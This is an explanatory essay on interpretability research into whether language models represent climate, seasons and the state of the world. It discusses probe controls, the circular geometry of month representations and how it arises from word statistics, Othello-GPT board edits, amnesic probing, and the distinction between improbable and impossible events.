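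A better control would assign each country a random temperature, so that every town in Norway might get 27 °C and every town in Thailand 4 °C. If a probe could predict these invented temperatures for new towns nearly as well as the real ones, recognising the country would be enough to explain its score on the real ones. Another control would shuffle the real temperatures among the towns of each country. This keeps the country averages, so if a probe did better with the true labels, the advantage would have to come from differences within countries.

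*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both kinds of control in a study of reasoning. Its probes take an activation from one step of a model's reasoning and predict whether an intervention with it will succeed. Success is more common at earlier steps, so a probe could score well by detecting only the step's position. One control gives each position a random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes outperform the second control, so they detect more than position. The same design would work for climate probes, with countries in place of positions.

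The table shows what each control would rule out if a temperature probe on a language model did clearly better than the control or still did well under it.

| Control | Explanation ruled out | Explanation still possible |
|---|---|---|
| New towns in familiar countries | The probe memorised each town's temperature | It learned one typical temperature per country |
| Random temperature for each town | The probe can fit any labels | It reads something related to temperature, such as latitude |
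| Random temperature for each country | The probe only recognises the country | It reads latitude or altitude |
| Static vectors for the words in a name | Simple associations of those words are enough | The model has associations with the particular place |
| Static vectors for the place itself | Simple associations with the place are enough | The model has richer associations |
| A continent left out of training | The probe learned a typical temperature for each region | It reads associations with words such as "cold" |

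### Can word statistics be a representation of the world?

Many researchers would say that what static embeddings contain can still count as a representation of the world, even if it comes only from word association. Someone who has never left Cairo can learn from books that Oslo is cold, and we would still say they know something about Oslo. Grand and colleagues point to people blind from birth who still know which colours are similar. In the McGovern Institute article *what words can convey* (2022), Evelina Fedorenko, one of the team, describes word co-occurrence as a powerful source of learning about things a person may never have perceived.

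In this view, knowing where a representation came from is not enough to settle what it represents. Liétard and colleagues take Word2Vec's success as evidence that models can learn geography from co-occurrence. Barenholtz takes the same kind of result as a reason to interpret probes of language models cautiously. These positions are compatible, because Liétard and colleagues are concerned with what models can learn from text, while Barenholtz is concerned with what a probe's score can prove.

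Whether Llama-2's map counts as "learned" depends on the definition. Results from static vectors support Li and colleagues' doubt that it does, since looking up a name's vector and applying a linear probe is a fairly simple function of the name. A defender of the map could object that the table of vectors was itself learned from billions of words of text.

A file of GloVe vectors represents the climate of a hundred cities in the weak sense that the information can be decoded from it. But nothing in the file uses that information, and Grand and colleagues stress that its words are connected only to other words, with no link to perception. If every arrangement that mirrors the world counted as a world model, this file would qualify, and the term would mean very little.

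Tests can distinguish stored associations from a representation of the current state more easily for weather than for climate. The sentences "The cold front has reached Paris but not Lyon" and "The cold front has reached Lyon but not Paris" contain the same words, so the averages of their static word vectors are identical, and no probe on those averages could tell which city the front has reached. If a probe on a language model's activations could tell, for cities and sentences that were not in the probe's training data, averaged word associations could not explain the result.

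## How do models represent the seasons, and where does that structure come from?

In most of the world the weather changes with the seasons, so a model that knows much about climate needs some representation of the time of year. Researchers have found that in several language models, the activations for the names of the twelve months form a circle in calendar order, with December next to January. This shows how the models represent the calendar, and is only indirectly evidence about weather. However, there is a detailed mathematical explanation of where the circle comes from, and probing studies of temperature still lack one.

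### The circle of months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for properties that a model represents with several directions at once. They took sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, grouped the most similar dictionary directions, and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which points vary most. In one group, the months formed a ring in the plane of two components. Another group contained a ring of weekdays.

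A circle is a convenient way to store the time of year. If we number the months from 1 to 12 and put month m at an angle of 30m degrees, its position is

(cos 30m°, sin 30m°)

A linear probe can read a seasonal cycle from these two numbers, because any smooth wave that repeats once a year is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. For example, Paris averages about 5 °C in January and 21 °C in July. The formula

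temperature = 13 − 6.9 × cos 30m° − 4 × sin 30m°

gives both values. It also gives 13 °C for April and October, when the true averages are about 12 and 13 °C.

The circle represents the date, not the temperature. April and October are about equally warm in Paris but lie on opposite sides of the circle. A model would still need a further step, like the formula, to get from the date to the weather.

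### Do models add months by turning the circle?

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle by giving them 144 prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B got 143 right and Mistral 7B got 125. GPT-2 got 10, slightly fewer than the 12 expected from random guessing. Its months form a circle too, so a model can contain the circle without being able to calculate with it.

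For the two models that could do the task, the team trained a probe to map the activation at the starting month's name onto an ideal circle. They then moved the activation to a different month's point and replaced everything outside the circle with its average over all prompts. If a model uses the circle, moving January to April's point should change the answer to "four months from January" from May to August. In the early layers, this intervention shifted the output towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. The effect was clearest for weekdays. It faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting month or day to the end of the prompt.

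The experiment shows that the models get the starting month from the circle, but it doesn't show how they add months to it. They may do this by rotating around the circle, so that "five months after November" would be a 150-degree turn from November to April. Small networks trained only on this kind of wrap-around arithmetic do something similar.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B uses a different method. To find the month five months after November, it treats November as 11, adds 5 to get 16, and converts 16 to April. They located the addition at layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. There they searched for a small part of the activation that holds the result, and copied it from one prompt to another.

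When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February", the month that corresponds to 14. When they copied it from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114. It gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. The model also represented 9 and 21 differently at this layer, although both correspond to September. A position on a twelve-month circle could not distinguish them, because both numbers fall at the same point.

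The model's mistakes fit this account. It answered 82% of the months questions correctly for intervals of up to a year, and most of its errors came when the answer fell in the next year. It did worse on longer intervals. For "twenty months after October", it gave the wrong month, but the copying experiment showed that it had often computed the correct sum, 30, and then failed to convert it to a month. Across the months prompts that it answered incorrectly, the sum was right in 63% of the interventions.

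The model adds using circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, rather than every 12. For a sum of 16, the circle with period 2 encodes that the number is even, and the one with period 10 encodes its last digit, 6. Most of this computation happens in only 28 neurons in layer 18. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Other models may have a similar number system, since *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) describes earlier work that found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 in three mid-sized models.

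The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Engels and colleagues changed the activation at the month's name, before the model does the addition. A model that converts November's position on the circle to the number 11 would respond to that change in the way they observed. Feucht and colleagues also found the circle at the month's name in Llama-3.1-8B, but at the end of the prompt it did not appear reliably until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

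The results from Feucht and colleagues conflict with a stronger claim by Engels and colleagues, that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. That claim now looks wrong for Llama-3.1-8B. It could still be right for Mistral 7B, which Feucht and colleagues did not test. They also studied only questions that count forwards.

Most questions about weather require getting from a month to its usual conditions, not adding months. Neither team tried the equivalent intervention for this, which would take the prompt "In November, Oslo is usually very", move the model's representation of November to May's point, and check whether "cold" became less likely.

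### Is there anything between the months?

The weather changes gradually from one month to the next. A model that represents the year as a continuous circle could place mid-April halfway between early April and early May, while a model with only twelve separate points, one per month, would need some other way to represent it.

Engels and colleagues saw signs of continuity for weekdays. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this more thoroughly, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times shifted the activation in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar-sized shifts.

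Gupta and colleagues then tried prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving Wednesday's activation along the ring barely changed the hour the model predicted. Moving it in a different direction, which separated early from late times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day, but not as a position between two weekdays. They conclude that the weekdays are seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring.

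The clock-time experiments did not test months, and dates may differ from clock times. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) gave an OpenAI text embedding model every date from "1st January" to "31st December", and the resulting vectors formed a loop. The loop therefore includes points between mid-April and mid-May, at least when the text names the dates. But these vectors are an embedding model's output, not activations inside a chatbot, and nobody changed a point on the loop to see whether anything uses it.

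### How word counts produce a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle to the way months occur together in text. They counted how often pairs of words appear within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia, for the 25,000 most common words. For words i and j, they compared the observed rate, P_ij, with the rate expected if the words were independent, P_i P_j:

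M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j))

If two words occur together twice as often as chance would predict, M_ij is 1/1.5, or 0.67. If they occur together less often than chance would predict, M_ij is negative.

Static word embeddings such as Word2Vec approximately learn the main eigenvectors of this table. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that only gets scaled up or down when multiplied by the table. The shape the months form in the embeddings therefore depends on the eigenvectors of the 12 × 12 part of the table that covers the months.

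Suppose that two months occur together at a rate that depends only on the time between them. January and February then have the same value as June and July, and December and January have that value too. Each row of the table is the row above it shifted by one place, which makes the table circulant. Call the value for a gap of d months C(d), and multiply the table by a wave, cos(kx), where x is the month. The result for month x is

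Σ C(d) cos(k(x + d)) = cos(kx) × Σ C(d) cos(kd)

The sum runs over all the gaps. The two sides are equal because a month d places ahead and a month d places behind have the same value, so the sine terms cancel. The right-hand side is the original wave multiplied by a number, so the wave is an eigenvector. The matching sine wave is also an eigenvector, as is every wave that fits a whole number of times into the year. The slowest waves complete one cycle a year. Plotting the months with the cosine on one axis and the sine on the other gives the circle.

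These slow waves show up most clearly if they have the largest multiplier, which depends on how quickly C falls as the gap grows. In the Wikipedia counts, the fall is close to exponential:

C(Δx) = Σ exp(−|Δx + 2n| / σ)

Here the year has a length of 2, so one month is 1/6, and σ sets how slowly the association fades. The sum is over all whole numbers n, because an "April" near a "January" could refer to the April after it, the one before it, or one in another year. With this kernel, the waves that complete n cycles a year have the amplitude

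a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k_n²)), where k_n = πn

The table shows this calculation for σ = 1, an illustrative value not fitted to the counts. The variance along each component is proportional to a_n².

| Cycles per year, n | k_n | a_n² | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.14 | 0.184 | 59% |
| 2 | 6.28 | 0.049 | 16% |
| 3 | 9.42 | 0.022 | 7% |

The once-a-year pair of waves has (1 + 4π²)/(1 + π²), or about 3.7, times the variance of the twice-a-year pair, so a plot of the two main components shows a circle. This formula is exact only for a very large number of evenly spaced words. For twelve months, the same kernel gives a ratio of about 3.5.

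The faster waves bend the circle out of its plane into roughly a saddle shape. Modell and colleagues had already noticed this bend in Mistral 7B. They suggest that it is useful because it lets the next layer read more kinds of pattern from the activation in a single linear step. This could matter for representing the climate of places such as Nairobi, which has two rainy seasons a year. A weighted sum of once-a-year waves can have only one peak a year, but adding twice-a-year waves allows two.

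Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes both in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The theory usually gets the relative sizes of the components right but not their absolute sizes. The word embedding for "May" is also out of place, because the word is usually a verb. Gemma has the same distortion when the prompt is only "May", but when "May" follows "The month of the year is", the distortion fades from layer to layer.

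The argument also applies to maps. If how often two US states occur together depends only on the distance between them, the main eigenvectors should be patterns that vary slowly across the country, for instance from east to west. Karkada and colleagues found such patterns in static embeddings and in Gemma. This could explain the map that Gurnee and Tegmark found in Llama-2, and why static embeddings contain so much of it.

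### Deleting the evidence

The circle of months does not depend on sentences that mention two months. Lists of months and date ranges such as "March to May" would be enough to produce a circle, but that alone would be little evidence about the seasons. Karkada and colleagues removed all the information about which months occur together by setting every entry for two months in the table of word pairs to zero, the value for unrelated words. They then computed new embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word. They left "May" out of the analysis, and the other eleven months still formed a circle in the right order. The similarities between months were also very close to the deleted values.

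The order must therefore come from the months' associations with other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" occur more often near "August". December and January end up close together because they both occur near words like "ski", even if no sentence mentions both months. Karkada and colleagues repeated the calculation with only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month pairs deleted, and the circle reappeared. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order.

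One weakness of the ten-word version is that the team chose words by scoring how closely each word's associations with the months followed a single wave over the year. This selection already builds in some of the calendar's order. The whole-vocabulary version doesn't have this problem, because nobody selected words for it.

### A hidden variable behind the words

To explain why the circle survives, Karkada and colleagues assume that an unseen variable, the time of year t, influences many words at once. Each word i has a base rate P(i) and a favourite time of year t_i. Its rate at time t is

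P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − t_i))

where g is highest at the word's favourite time, falls off on either side, and averages zero over the year. Apart from this shared influence, the words occur independently. Averaging over the year gives the rate at which two words occur together:

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) × (1 + K(t_i − t_j))

K depends only on the gap between the times of year when the two words are used most. So the symmetry that the derivation first assumed now follows from the seasons.

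Suppose every seasonal word is 50% more common than average at its peak and 50% less common half a year later, with a smooth wave in between. Then K is half of 0.5² times a cosine, so it ranges from +0.125 to −0.125. Two winter words occur together 12.5% more often than chance, while a winter word and a summer word occur together 12.5% less often. The effect is weak for any one pair, but a thousand seasonal words form about half a million pairs that follow the same pattern, so deleting the 66 pairs of different months hardly changes the overall pattern.

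The model is deliberately simple and leaves out other ways that real words differ, such as topic and grammar. Karkada and colleagues show that the circle remains when they add properties that vary independently of the season.

### What the circle says about weather

People write about skiing in December partly because there is snow on the mountains then. The season affects the weather, the weather affects what people do and write, and a network trained on that writing can recover the time of year from the text alone. In this sense, the circle reflects the physical seasons.

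However, the hidden variable is the time of year, not the weather. Holidays, school terms and sports seasons also follow the calendar, and words about them could preserve the circle just as well as "ski" or "hurricane". Repeating the ten-word calculation once with only weather words and once with only words such as "Christmas" and "semester" could separate the two effects. If both sets restored the circle, its presence in a model would not show that the model connects months with weather. In static embeddings, city names' similarity to "cold" and "warm" correlates with the cities' temperatures. This is more direct evidence that text carries information about temperature, but it concerns places and annual averages, not months.

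A static embedding arranges the months in a circle, which is enough to recover the time of year but not to explain why it matters. The embedding has no way to represent that the seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis, or even that January is warm in some places and cold in others.

### January in Sydney

The southern hemisphere is a good test of whether a model connects months with weather. In English Wikipedia, "ski" is associated with December, but Australians ski from about June to early October. Unlike a static embedding, a language model can use context to treat January as a winter month for Paris and a summer month for Sydney, just as Gemma can use context to treat "May" as a month.

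A linear probe could detect whether a model does this. If the activation for "January in Sydney" contained only separate information about the month and the city, the probe's prediction would be one amount for the month plus another for the city. The table shows the closest that any such sum can come to four rounded monthly averages.

| Month and city | Actual (°C) | Best sum (°C) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
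| January, Paris | 5 | 11.5 | +6.5 |
| July, Paris | 21 | 14.5 | −6.5 |
| January, Sydney | 23 | 16.5 | −6.5 |
| July, Sydney | 13 | 19.5 | +6.5 |

The sum makes July 3 °C warmer than January in both cities, and each of its four temperature estimates is wrong by 6.5 °C. A probe that got all four right would show that the network had already combined the month with the place. Averaged static vectors could not pass this test, because the average of the vectors for "January" and "Sydney" is also a sum. The test should use small southern towns that few texts describe in any particular month, so that the network is less likely to have stored a phrase such as "Sydney in January".

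Nobody appears to have published this test, or an intervention that moves a place from one hemisphere to the other. Models' answers don't settle the matter either. Kuznetsov and colleagues asked about land in both hemispheres, but only for July, so their results can't show whether the answers reverse with the seasons. Current chatbots can certainly state that Australia has summer in January, but we lack evidence about whether they store this as a fact about Australia or compute it from a representation of the month and the latitude.

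### A line for temperature

The closest thing to a direct finding about temperature is in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026). They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 150 prompts of the form "Today it's 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside", with different numbers, and recorded the layer 19 activation at the last token of each. The activations lay along a slightly curved line in order of temperature.

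The team also tested whether the model uses the line. They took a prompt from near the middle of the temperature range, added ", which is", and moved the activation along the line in small steps. They tracked the probabilities of seven words: freezing, cold, chilly, nice, warm, hot and burning. The probabilities changed smoothly and as expected from the cold end to the hot end. By the definition used here, the model therefore uses this representation of temperature, at least when it chooses a word to describe the day.

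But every prompt stated the temperature as a number. The line might represent how large the number is, with the words "degrees Fahrenheit outside" determining which adjectives the model attaches to it. Bhalla and colleagues found a similar line for ages, using prompts such as "They are 40 years old". A method for grouping sparse autoencoder features picked out a separate group for the temperature line without using temperature labels, which is some evidence that the line represents something more specific than the size of a number. However, that group could still reflect the kind of sentence rather than the warmth of the day.

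A better test would describe the temperature without giving a number. If the activation for "The pond has frozen over and our breath is steaming" fell at the cold end of a line fitted only to numbers, the line would represent something about the weather. The same test could show whether the model links temperature to the calendar. If it does, "It is a typical January afternoon in Oslo" should fall near the cold end and "It is a typical January afternoon in Sydney" near the warm end.

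## Does the model use what a probe can read?

A probe can read a property that plays no part in a network's output, even when the network has learned nothing. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained probes to read the state of the board from the activations of a small network that predicts moves in the game Othello. When they gave the network random weights, the probes still classified 74% of the squares correctly, compared with 53% for always answering "empty". Yet 93% of the untrained network's predicted moves were illegal. Random weights scramble the list of past moves without erasing it, so a probe can still work out part of the board.

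Testing whether a network uses a property requires changing how the network represents it, as in the experiment that moved one month to another month's point on the circle. Othello is especially well suited to such tests because the rules of the game determine exactly what should follow from each change.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so a single move can alter distant parts of the board.

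Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. They trained it to predict the next move from a list of squares, such as "E3, D3, C4", without giving it the rules or any information about the board. In new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A version trained without one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well on games that included it (0.02%), which shows that the network had not simply memorised games.

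The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, but probes that were small neural networks got only 1.7% wrong at their best layer.

For the intervention, the team ran part of a game through the network, picked a disc and adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe read the opposite colour. The network then predicted the next move. If the edited board had N legal moves, the team took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Scored against the edited board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Each illegal move in the list takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means that at least 94% of the edited boards had no errors.

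The edit only worked when the team repeated it over several layers. After an edit at one layer, the next layer tended to restore the disc's original colour, because attention brought in unedited information from earlier moves.

### Mine and yours

The linear probes failed because they were trained to read whether a disc was black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network to read whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with 75% for the black-or-white probes.

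| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | black |
| Black | yours | white |
| White | mine | white |
| White | yours | black |

"Mine" means black on one move and white on the next, so the colour of a piece can't be computed as a weighted sum of whose turn it is and whose piece it is. The same is true of months and seasons. Suppose a network represented whether it was summer or winter at a place, and which hemisphere the place was in. It would have enough information to tell January from July, but a linear probe for the month would fail. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher looked for the wrong variable.

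The linear version also makes the edit much simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues replaced the activation x at each layer with

x′ = x + αv

where v is the probe's direction for "mine" at that square and α sets the strength. The predictions then had 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Pushing towards "empty" instead made the network treat a disc as if nobody had played it (0.02 errors against 2.73).

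### Could the probe be reading the legal moves?

*Large language models learn to represent the world*, a blog post about the first Othello study, raises an objection that its author could not refute. In most positions, much of the board can be inferred from the list of legal moves. Any network that predicts legal moves must contain that list in some form, so a probe could use it to reconstruct much of the board. Editing "the board" would then amount to editing the list of legal moves, which would explain why the predictions changed to match. The board would not be an "emergent" world model in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense, because a simple function of the output could also produce it. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) makes a similar point and suggests that Othello-GPT may have learned only what it needs to choose a move.

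*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) provides some evidence for this view. Researchers trained models on Othello games, then fine-tuned them to output the whole board. The boards were often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently had the same legal moves as the right ones. The models seem to have kept enough of the board to find legal moves and lost some of the rest.

In The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023), Kenneth Li points to a harder test from the original study. The team edited the network's activations to represent boards that no legal game can produce, such as one with two separate groups of discs. The network's predictions then averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. This rules out the explanation that the network had merely learned which moves tend to follow which sequences. It is a weaker answer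 to the objection about legal moves, because an impossible board also has legal moves, and the edit could have written a list of them directly into the activations.

Nanda and colleagues' simpler edit is a better reply. For a given square, they pushed the model's activations in the same direction whatever the rest of the board looked like, but the correct change in legal moves depends on the other discs. The table shows two invented rows of four squares. In both, the edit changes square 2 from "yours" to "mine", and only moves that trap discs within the row count as legal.

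| Row before the edit | Legal move | Row after the edit | Legal move |
|---|---|---|---|
| mine, yours, empty, empty | square 3 | mine, mine, empty, empty | none |
| empty, yours, yours, empty | none | empty, mine, yours, empty | square 4 |

The same edit removes a legal move in one row and creates one in the other. If the direction represented particular legal moves, adding it would favour the same moves every time. Later layers must combine the edited disc with its neighbours to get the right answer in a thousand varied test positions.

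The order in which the board and the legal moves become readable also counts against the objection for the first half of the game. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which they could read the full board and the earliest at which they could read all the legal moves. If the network derived the board from the moves, the moves would be readable first. Until about the middle of the game they were not, but after that they often were. Late in the game almost any empty square is a legal move, so the network may use a shortcut that doesn't need the whole board. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed the predictions correctly in the second half (0.11 errors against 1.99), which suggests that the network uses both methods.

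The objection would apply to weather too. A probe that seems to detect rain after "She stepped outside and opened her" may only be detecting that the next word is likely to be "umbrella". As with the Othello rows, a good test would make the same edit to the model's internal representation in different contexts. Changing "dry" to "precipitation has started" should make the model predict rain when the text gives a temperature of 10 °C, and snow when it gives −5 °C.

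### Erasing a property

Researchers can also remove a property instead of changing it. Elazar and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2021 and named it amnesic probing. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, describe the basic procedure, which is to train a probe, remove what it reads from the activations, and repeat. Each removal uses the formula with which Barenholtz took climate words out of static embeddings:

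x′ = x − (x · u)u

Here u is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. A second probe may still find some of the property along another direction, so the researchers keep removing directions until new probes do no better than guessing. They then run the rest of the network on the altered activations. If its predictions get worse, it may have been using the property. Amnesic probing measures how much worse the network's predictions get, whereas Barenholtz measured how much worse a new probe did.

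A small invented example shows the main difficulty. Suppose a city's activation is (2, 1) and the direction for temperature is u = (0.6, 0.8). Then x · u = 2, and removing the temperature gives

x′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The result has no component along u, as intended. But the edit also cut the first number from 2 to 0.8. If that number also encoded latitude, the model might then do worse at naming the city's country, and a researcher could mistakenly conclude that the model uses temperature to name the country. Temperature and latitude are so closely related that any climate experiment would face this problem.

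A large edit can also degrade the model's output in general, by producing activations unlike any the later layers received in training. The usual check is to remove the same number of random directions, or add random noise of the same size, and see whether the output degrades as much.

Conversely, a model may use a property even when editing its representation of that property hardly changes the output. Later layers may restore the property, as they did in Othello-GPT after edits to a single layer. The network may also hold the property in a form that linear probes can't read. For example, removing the best linear directions for "black" and "white" from Othello-GPT could leave "mine" and "yours" almost untouched, along with everything the network needs to choose a legal move.

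### Moving a city

Chen and colleagues tested whether language models use their representations of location, the closest well-studied property to climate. They trained probes to predict cities' coordinates from the activations of DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, both models with under two billion weights. They then adjusted the activations in small steps to move the probe's prediction closer to the city's true location or further from it.

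In their first test, they trained a classifier to name a city's country from the last layer's activations. Moving an earlier layer's activations towards the true location made the classifier more accurate, moving them away made it less accurate, and random noise made no difference. When they replaced Tokyo's location with that of Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan, China and South Korea, but not enough to change its answer. This shows that changes in location carry through to the last layer. But the classifier is a kind of probe, so the test doesn't show that the model uses location when it writes text.

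In the second test, the team examined GPT-Neo's own predictions. They gave the model prompts of the form "Paris is located in the country of", with the city's district added, and edited layer 12 at the last token of the city's name.

| Measure | Towards the true location | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.18 points | −49.6 points |
| Correct country among the top five | +0.35 points | −69.8 points |
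| Score (logit) of the correct country | +0.012 | −9.25 |

A logit is a token's score before the network converts scores to probabilities. If the other scores stay the same, a drop of 9.25 in the correct country's logit divides its odds by about 10,000.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the language models have an internal model of space that governs their behaviour. The researchers suggest that the improvements were small because GPT-Neo was already close to the best it could do. But the edits away from the true location reduced accuracy to nearly zero, so accuracy must have started at about 50%, which left plenty of room for improvement. If GPT-Neo named the wrong country because it had the wrong location, correcting the location should have fixed many of its mistakes, but it fixed about one answer in 500. Perhaps GPT-Neo mostly recalls the country as a separate fact, or perhaps later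 layers undid the correction.

The large losses are also weaker evidence than they look. A probe's error is smallest when the location is exactly right but has no upper limit, so taking 80 steps away from the true location could push an activation far outside its normal range. The paper reports a random-noise control for the classifier but not for GPT-Neo's predictions, so general damage to the activations could explain the collapse. A more convincing test would edit Tokyo's activation until the probe placed it at Buenos Aires, then check whether GPT-Neo wrote "Argentina".

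### Above, below and behind

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model names an object's new position after an edit to its activations. They gave a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights short descriptions of where everyday objects were, such as a cup above a table with a book to the cup's left. Linear probes could read these spatial relations almost perfectly. The team found three axes in the activations that roughly matched left–right, above–below and front–behind. They then pushed the activation along one of these axes and asked the model where the object was.

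The model gave the intended answer in 446 of 600 cases, or 74.3%. It did so every time for "above", "below" and "left", 79% of the time for "right" and 62% for "in front", but only 5% for "behind". Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is harder to isolate because it has several words. That can't explain the result for "behind", which is a single word.

The directions themselves may be a better explanation. If two relations were exact opposites, reversing one direction would give the other, leaving an angle of 0° between them. At layer 24, the angle after reversal was 15° for left and right but 84° for in front and behind, so the latter two directions were nearly perpendicular. Reducing the activations to three axes lowered the 84° angle to 6°. Much of the tidy geometry therefore comes from the reduction, and an edit along the third axis may have little to do with how the model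 represents "behind".

Even the perfect scores have two possible explanations. The team added the direction at the last token, just before the model answered, and counted a success when the answer contained the right word. The edit might have moved the cup in an internal layout of the scene, or it might only have made the word "above" more likely. Asking about a consequence of the move could help distinguish the two explanations. For example, if the edit did move the cup above the table, and the lamp is above the cup, the model should also place the lamp above the table.

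Bhalla and colleagues' edits along a line of temperatures changed which word the model used for the day, but they did not test whether the edits also changed its predictions about ice on a pond.

### Keeping track of a described situation

A model that reads "it started to rain at noon" and, a few sentences later, "the sky had cleared by three" has to update its representation of the weather. The nearest evidence on whether models do this comes from a 2021 study by Li, Nye and Andreas, which used a probe to read the contents of beakers after a series of instructions. The probe, which Andreas described in a talk, did somewhat better than assuming that nothing had changed. Li, Hopkins and colleagues later said that the model encoded the state "at least weakly", while the state could be read accurately according to Li, Cao and Cheung, who also mention a later study that got negative results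 in a harder version of the task.

Li, Cao and Cheung think such conflicts arise because a model often doesn't need to represent the whole situation. Suppose a text describes which objects are in which boxes. To report how many objects each box contains, a model can keep the counts and discard each object's location. It could not then work out what happens if someone moves the key to box C.

To test this, they gave language models a row of containers and asked for the steps that would rearrange the objects in them. They probed for several levels of detail, from the full situation down to only what was needed to choose the next step, such as which object to handle. Llama 2 with 13 billion weights solved only 3% of the problems with just examples in the prompt, but 88% after fine-tuning. In models that did well, the activations tended to keep what mattered for the goal and lose the fuller description.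 Models that performed close to chance didn't preserve any level of detail well.

Negative probing results are hard to interpret because a model may discard information that the question doesn't require. If the question is whether to take an umbrella, a model can reduce a long description of the weather to "yes" and discard the information about wind and temperature. A probe for wind would then fail at the end of the prompt, even though the same model might keep that information if the question were about sailing. A fair test would use a question that requires the property, and then probe for it.

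*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) also found partial representations, in models fine-tuned on valid sequences of moves for stacking blocks. Linear probes could read most facts about the blocks, but not reliably which block was on top of which. Facts about a single object were generally easier to read than relations between two. Part of the difference may come from how the probes were trained. The easiest fact to read was whether the robot arm was empty, which was true about half the time, so the probe had a balanced set of examples. If the difference is real, "it is raining" may be easier to read from a model than "the front lies between Paris and Lyon".

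A model may also build a representation from its prompt and then fail to use it. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) cites recent work by Michael Lepori and others that argues this can happen. So even if a probe correctly tracked when the rain started and stopped, researchers would still have to edit the representation to test whether the model uses it.

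### Improbable and impossible events

A model of the weather should also distinguish rare events from impossible ones. Snow in Cairo is very unlikely, while a puddle freezing at 30 °C in the open air would break the laws of physics. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for this distinction inside language models. They used four categories, illustrated by ways to chill a drink: with ice (probable), with snow (improbable), with fire (impossible) and with yesterday (inconceivable).

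For each pair of categories, the team took matching sentences, subtracted the activation at the final full stop of one from that of the other, and averaged the differences. To classify a new pair of sentences, they checked which one's activation lay further along this average direction. They found the directions with one set of sentences and tested them on others, including biological impossibilities and sentences about objects that act like people.

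In models with at least two billion weights, the directions did at least as well as sentence probability, and sometimes much better. They also worked on pairs designed to mislead a method based on word associations. In one pair, either a traveller or a microscope funds scientific research. "Microscope" is more closely associated with science, but only the traveller could fund it. The distinction between improbable and impossible events appeared last, both during training and as model size increased.

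Lepori and colleagues also used the directions to predict how many people would call an event possible. The table shows some of their examples for Gemma 2 9B, with predictions from the directions and from the probability of the sentence.

| Event | People who said "possible" | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
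| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Going five hours without sleep | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Going five days without sleep | 53% | 67% | 63% |
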